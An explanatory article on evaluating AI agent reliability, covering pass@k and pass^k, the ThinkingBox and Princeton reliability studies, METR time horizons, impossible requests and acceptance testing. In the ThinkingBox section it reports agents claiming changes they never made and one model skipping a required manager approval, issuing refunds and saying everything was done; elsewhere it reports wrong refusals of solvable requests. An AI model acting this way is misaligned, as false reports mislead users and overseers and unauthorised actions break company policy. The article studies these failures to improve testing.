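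Checking an action beforehand is most useful when a mistake would be expensive. Suppose an action is wrong 1% of the time and a check catches 90% of the errors. The check saves an average of $1.80 per action if a mistake costs $200, as with a non-refundable ticket, but less than a cent if a mistake costs $1 to undo. A builder can sort the agent's tools in advance, letting it read freely, checking reversible changes afterwards, and requiring a check or a person's approval before any payment, deletion or message to an outsider.

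This check should run automatically, because the agents in the October study seldom inspected the state even though they were instructed to do so when unsure. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a validator that blocks inapplicable actions before they take effect, but they did not test whether agents would recover after a block. The validator also needs an up-to-date state, since an action that was safe when the agent wrote the plan may be unsafe by the time the agent carries it out.

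The order of the steps in a plan matters too. An agent booking a trip can confirm that every flight and hotel is available, and place free holds where possible, before it pays for anything. If a later booking then falls through, the agent can still change the rest of the trip.

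## Judging whether the agent is reliable enough

An agent that carries out a request correctly once may get it wrong the next time. Before letting it work without supervision, a builder needs to know how often it succeeds and whether it fails on the same instances each time.

### Why an average can mislead

Suppose one agent has a pass rate of 0.5 on every instance, while another always succeeds on half of the instances and always fails on the rest. Both succeed in 50% of runs, so telling them apart requires running each agent several times on every instance (here, eight).

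| | Pass rate of 0.5 on every instance | Half always succeed, half always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 50% | 50% |
| Instances solved at least once | 99.6% | 50% |
| Instances solved all eight times | 0.4% | 50% |

The first agent nearly always produces a valid plan within eight attempts, so retries and a sound verifier would fix most of its failures. Retries don't help the second agent, but a builder who finds out which instances it fails on can send those to a solver or a person.

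Researchers call the last two rows *pass@8* and *pass^8*. For instances with pass rates $p_i$, the general formulas are

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{mean}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \text{mean}\left[p_i^k\right]$$

Pass@k is another name for coverage. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) credits pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests by talking to a simulated user and changing a database.

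Pass@k suits work in which failed attempts do no harm and a reliable verifier picks the result, such as drafting an itinerary, while pass^k suits work in which every run takes effect, such as issuing refunds. A pass^k score can't be interpreted without its $k$, because the score falls as $k$ grows. Even an agent with a 99% pass rate on every instance scores 92% on pass^8 and 82% on pass^20.

The same distinction applies to how much results vary. If $\bar{p}$ is the average pass rate, the variance of a single run's outcome splits into two parts:

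$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\text{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between instances}} + \underbrace{\text{mean}\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right]}_{\text{within instances}}$$

Both agents above have a total variance of 0.25, which is entirely within instances for the first agent and entirely between instances for the second. Running each instance once can't separate these two kinds of variance, so a test has to run at least some instances more than once.

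### 507 business requests, 20 runs each

Li and colleagues built a test environment called ThinkingBox at Microsoft and ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 requests. The requests come from online retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support and a consulting firm's IT and HR support. The agent must question a simulated user, follow a written policy and update the right records. A program then compares the final database with the expected one, and on 30 requests a language model also checks the agent's final message.

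| Model | Successful runs | Requests never solved | Solved sometimes | Solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 54 | 415 | 38 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average success rate, but Opus succeeded on every attempt for nearly twice as many requests, while GPT-5.4 failed on every attempt for fewer than half as many. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of requests at least once but only 13% on every attempt. If the builder can let an agent try a request several times in a copy of the database and has a sound way to pick the successful run, Kimi-K3 is the most promising of the five. Otherwise, Opus is the better choice.

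(These counts are easier to interpret than the study's published pass^20 scores. One way to estimate pass^20 from 20 runs is to count only requests with 20 successes. Another is to raise the observed success rate to the 20th power, which gives a request with 19 successes a score of 36% instead of 0%. Claude Opus 5's published score matches the first method and most of the others match the second, so the scores are not directly comparable.)

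Success rates also differ widely between kinds of request, which the overall average doesn't show. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of retail runs but only 50% of travel runs, compared with 68% of travel runs for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 is therefore the better choice for a hotel chain that cares mainly about the average success rate on travel requests, even though the two models are level overall.

Many failures looked like successes. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 of the models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed something in the database and ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no error message. But 78% of the failed runs left a wrong value in some database field, and 43% left a change that nobody had asked for.

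Microsoft describes a case in which an agent told a traveller that it had added a request for a quiet room, but the field for special requests was still empty. Agents can also make changes that they aren't allowed to make. In Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, company policy required a manager's approval before an agent could move a traveller from a suite to a cheaper room. In 15 of 20 runs, Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded the difference and told the traveller that everything was done, so the traveller would probably have rated the service highly.

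The figures have some weaknesses. Most of the hosted models ran at medium reasoning effort with at most 4,096 tokens per reply, which may have limited the performance of some. The simulated user was another language model whose phrasing changed from run to run, which accounts for some of the variation in the results. It also sometimes invented details. Two language models flagged about 6% of its replies as containing an important unsupported claim or a contradiction, but human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. Real customers are probably less cooperative and more forgetful than the simulated user.

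### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Repeated success is only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures in four groups, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Group | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs on an instance all succeed or all fail |
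| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy retained when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | Accuracy retained when data formats or tool names change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy retained when the request is worded differently |
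| Predictability | Calibration | Whether runs given 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Average squared gap between confidence and outcome, subtracted from 1 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs that break no rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and disastrously the other 1% could still have a high average.

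Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task. They also reworded each request five ways, made tools fail at random with 20% probability, and asked the agent after each run how confident it was.

Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but the overall reliability score improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but some did noticeably worse when a request was merely reworded. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

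The findings on confidence matter most for deciding what to delegate. Recent models are much better calibrated, but their discrimination, or how well their confidence separates successes from failures, improved only on τ-bench. On GAIA it stayed flat, and in some of the newest models it got worse. An agent that reports 70% confidence after every run and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which runs failed.

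Suppose an agent would succeed on 80 of 100 requests, and the builder sends the 30 with the lowest confidence to a person. If those 30 include 18 of the 20 failures, the agent succeeds on 68 of the remaining 70, or 97%. If confidence is unrelated to success, the agent succeeds on 80% of the requests it keeps.

The same research group maintains the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, which reach the same conclusion and recommend minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before deployment. How reliable an agent must be depends on whether anyone reviews its output. A 90% success rate may be fine for a coding assistant whose suggestions a programmer reads, but unacceptable for an agent that changes customer accounts on its own.

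### Objections to the reliability measures

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measures because two imperfect agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the two agents with a 50% average do. They accept the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable, but only for a perfect agent, which would always succeed and could safely report full confidence.

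Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool, for example, should produce different ideas each time. In planning, this objection applies to the measures of actions, since an agent that finds two valid orders for the same errands has done nothing wrong. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that users drop any measure that conflicts with their purpose. An auditor who has to reconstruct what the agent did might want to keep the measures of actions.

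The formula for outcome consistency has a more awkward property. For $\hat{p}_i$, the observed success rate on instance $i$, it is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \text{mean}\left[(2\hat{p}_i - 1)^2\right]$$

An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score of 1. If the success rate on an instance rises from 5% to 50%, the score for that instance falls from 0.81 to 0, although the agent has become far more useful. Progress on hard tasks can therefore look like declining consistency, and small models may score well partly because they fail every time. Five runs are also few, so an agent with a true pass rate of 0.5 on every instance would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

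This measure makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so it can't explain the whole trend. But two of the three robustness measures, which make up another two-ninths, were already close to their maximum for most models, so they had little room to rise. The flat overall score is therefore weaker evidence of stagnation than the separate results on discrimination.

The ThinkingBox results also suggest that consistency can change quickly. GPT-6 Astra, which the Princeton study did not include, had the same outcome in all 20 runs for 75% of requests, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4. Many of those outcomes were failures, but a builder can at least plan around failures that happen every time.

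Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, one agent design for each, and a language model to judge safety. They excluded 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong reference answers. Accuracy and calibration were better on the remaining tasks. When an agent fails the same instance in every run, it is worth checking the answer key before blaming the agent.

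### More reliability, shorter jobs

Getting more reliability from an agent usually means giving it smaller jobs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this for software work, where it defines a job's length as the time a human expert would need. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of job it completes in 50% of attempts, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes in 80% of attempts.

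According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reported in May 2026 that the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. The companies' strongest internal models probably reached at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%. METR had earlier measured GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Both horizons have grown several times over, but the 80% horizon is still much shorter than the 50% horizon.

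METR's standard method assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. If $H$ is the 50% horizon and $t$ is the length of the job, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta \ln\frac{H}{t}$$

A 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours give $\beta \approx 0.67$. On the same curve, the model would reach 90% reliability on jobs of about 27 minutes and 99% on jobs of about 44 seconds. The 99% figure is only a rough extrapolation, because it lies far from the points that determine the curve, but it illustrates why a builder who needs 99% reliability can't tell from a 12-hour headline figure which jobs the model can handle.

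Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the straight-line assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, and rose roughly in a straight line elsewhere. A model can therefore advance from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons between 2 and 30 minutes are also hard to estimate precisely, because a small change in success rate shifts them a lot.

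The 12-hour figure is also uncertain, with a range of 5 to 61 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the similarly wide range for Claude Opus 4.6 to the small number of very long tasks, whose human times are often guesses, and to models having solved nearly all the tasks in the test. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47% but barely changes their doubling time. The May figures are probably out of date too. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that capabilities had also become harder to measure.

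Agents can be much less reliable on real work than on these tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons are estimates and the kinds of work differ, so the exact ratios are debatable, but a gap that large is a good reason to test an agent on one's own jobs.

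A horizon also averages over different jobs of the same length. An 80% horizon of 1.5 hours might mean that the model succeeds four times out of five on every such job, or that it always succeeds on 80% of them. Distinguishing these cases requires running each job several times.

### Requests that no plan can satisfy

Some requests have no valid plan, and a reliable agent should recognise them. When Valmeekam and colleagues added an impossible condition to the goals of 100 small Blocksworld instances, o1-preview correctly identified 27% as unsolvable. In another 19% it returned an empty plan without explanation, and in the remaining 54% it gave a complete plan that could not work.

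The October 2026 comparison of offline and online planning found even lower rates. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made solvable instances impossible with small changes, such as removing the only truck in the destination city. The models recognised that the instances were impossible in 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%). Of the 22 correct recognitions in offline planning, 13 came from a single instance in which the robot could never pick up a ball. In online planning, about nine in ten of the misses ended with the agent attempting an illegal action, so they did more than waste computation.

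An agent could recognise every impossible request by refusing everything, so evaluators also have to count wrong refusals. The October study found only 1 wrong refusal in 1,440 episodes on solvable instances. o1-preview made none on 600 ordinary Blocksworld instances. But when random strings replaced the names, it wrongly refused 11.5% of solvable instances and recognised only 16% of unsolvable ones.

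If 100 of every 1,000 requests are impossible, an agent with those last rates would correctly refuse 16 requests and wrongly refuse about 104, so only 13% of its refusals would be right. Wrong refusals can outnumber correct ones even when the rate of wrong refusals is modest, because most requests are solvable.

The best balance depends on how much harm each error does. If accepting an impossible request does harm $m$ and refusing a solvable one does harm $r$, the agent should refuse when its estimated probability that no plan exists is above $r/(r+m)$. With a sound verifier, an invalid plan never reaches the user, so $m$ is little more than the effort wasted on some failed attempts, and the agent should refuse only when it is fairly sure that no plan exists. If the agent acts as it goes and its mistakes do serious harm, it should stop and ask much sooner.

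A refusal is also more useful when it gives a reason that someone can check. "Joseph and Andrew can't both fit in the late afternoon" takes a minute to confirm from their free hours, while confirming a bare "no solution exists" may require a solver.

These recognition rates come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, so they may not hold for current reasoning models. Reasoning sharply reduced wrong refusals in the Bangla planning benchmark, but a model that makes fewer wrong refusals may still fail to recognise impossible requests. Builders should include impossible requests in their own tests, made by slightly changing solvable ones so that the agent can't identify them by their style.

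### An acceptance test

A builder can combine these points into a test that the agent has to pass before it goes into service:

1. Draw instances from real requests, and sort them into difficulty levels using the pilot tests. Include some with no valid plan.
2. Fix the model, prompt, tools and verifier, and write down the required success rate for each level before running anything.
3. Run the agent on every instance from a fresh copy of the environment, and repeat a smaller set of instances about eight times. Vary the wording of the requests.
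4. Check the final state instead of the agent's report. Look for wrong, missing and unrequested changes.
5. Record how many instances the agent solves never, sometimes and every time.
6. Weight the levels by how often they occur in real use, and count severe errors separately.

For a trip with many valid itineraries, the program should check that the final state meets the constraints and that the bookings in the system match the plan.

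The weights can change the result greatly. Suppose an agent succeeds on 99% of easy instances, 90% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones. It would average 76% on a test set with equal numbers of each. If 80% of real requests are easy, 15% medium and 5% hard, it will succeed on about 95% of them. But it will still fail on 60% of the hard requests, so it should hand those over even if the weighted average looks good enough.

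**How many runs.** If an agent's true success rate is 99%, it gets through $n$ independent runs without a failure with probability $0.99^n$. To support a claim of at least 99% reliability with 95% confidence, this probability has to be no more than 5%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

So the agent needs 299 runs without a failure. If it fails once, it needs 473 runs in total, and if it fails twice, it needs 628. The table lists the numbers for other targets.

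| Reliability to support | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

These numbers apply to each difficulty level separately. Showing 99% reliability at three levels takes about 900 runs, because 300 successes on easy instances are no evidence about hard ones.

The runs also have to be independent, which in practice means using different instances. Suppose the agent always fails on 2% of instances and always succeeds on the others. With 300 different instances, the chance of seeing no failures is about 0.2%. With 15 instances run 20 times each, it is 74%, although the total number of runs is the same. Repeated runs are still needed to measure consistency, but they can't replace a broad sample.

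In the ThinkingBox data, Claude Opus 5 scored 66.5% over 10,140 runs. If those runs were all independent, the standard error of the score would be about 0.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues calculate 1.9 points, because the runs cover only 507 different requests.

An agent has to be considerably better than its target to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% would complete 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 99.9% would do so 74% of the time. Repeating a failed test until the agent passes defeats its purpose, because an agent with a true rate of exactly 99% passes one test in 20 but has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

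If running 300 instances per level is too expensive, the builder can make a weaker claim, such as 95% reliability from 59 runs without a failure, and have a person approve the agent's important actions while evidence from real use accumulates. Runs from real use count towards the total only if someone checks their final states too, and the model, tools and mix of requests stay the same.
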